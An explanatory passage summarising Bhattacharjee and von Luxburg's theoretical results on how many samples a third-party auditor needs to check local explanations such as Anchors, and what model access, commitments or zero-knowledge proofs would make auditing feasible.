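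The auditor chooses a threshold γ and wants to know what share of inputs have explanations with a local loss of at least γ. It receives n random inputs with their predictions and explanations, and it can't choose inputs of its own. A workable method is to split the cases into two groups and test the explanations from one group on the inputs in the other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, this needs at most about

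1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the share. With γ and ε₁ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000/λ. It comes to a million cases if every region covers at least 1% of inputs, and to ten million at 0.1%.

No other method can avoid this growth in general. For any auditor and almost any data distribution, there are a model and an explainer for which the auditor gives a wrong estimate with probability at least 1/3, unless n is nearly proportional to 1/λ or larger. The explainer in this proof has the same form as Anchors, with box-shaped regions and a constant prediction in each. An auditor can test an explanation only on inputs that fall in its region, and small regions contain few of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct random models for which pooling evidence from many regions does not help, because a handful of inputs in a region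 carries no information about which of two values the share of bad explanations has.

The theorem is about the worst case, so a particular explainer with small regions may be easier to audit. It also concerns estimating a share, whereas one counterexample is enough to refute an explanation that claims to hold without exception. The auditor must still find an input that matches the explanation, and a dishonest lender can make this unlikely by adding conditions. If an anchor fixes 20 independent yes/no features and each value has a probability of one half, only about one other applicant in a million matches it.

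### How small the regions are

Honest explainers can produce tiny regions too. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. Each explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier. For a point on the outer sphere, any such explanation is either wrong on at least a sixth of the data in its ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all data. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion.

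Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same difficulty in practice, especially with images, but they argue this from published examples instead of measuring coverage. For instance, hardly any real photographs would match the patches in an image anchor. They think anchors can be audited, however, on tables with few features.

Passing such an audit would not be enough to justify trust. They note that an explanation can match the model closely in its region and still mislead people in some other way.

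### What an auditor would need

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or even its training data. They leave open exactly what access would be enough.

If auditors were allowed to choose inputs, they could draw them directly from an explanation's region, and a few hundred would give a good estimate of the local loss, however small the region is. The inputs would need to be realistic, because a classifier like the one by Slack and colleagues behaves differently on artificial ones, and realistic inputs would be difficult to draw.

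With the parameters, the auditor could run an entailment check without relying on samples, provided the network is small enough for a solver. The auditor would also need to know that the lender uses these parameters for its decisions. To show this, the lender could publish a commitment for the auditor to compare with the parameters it received, and give each applicant a zero-knowledge proof that refers to the same commitment.
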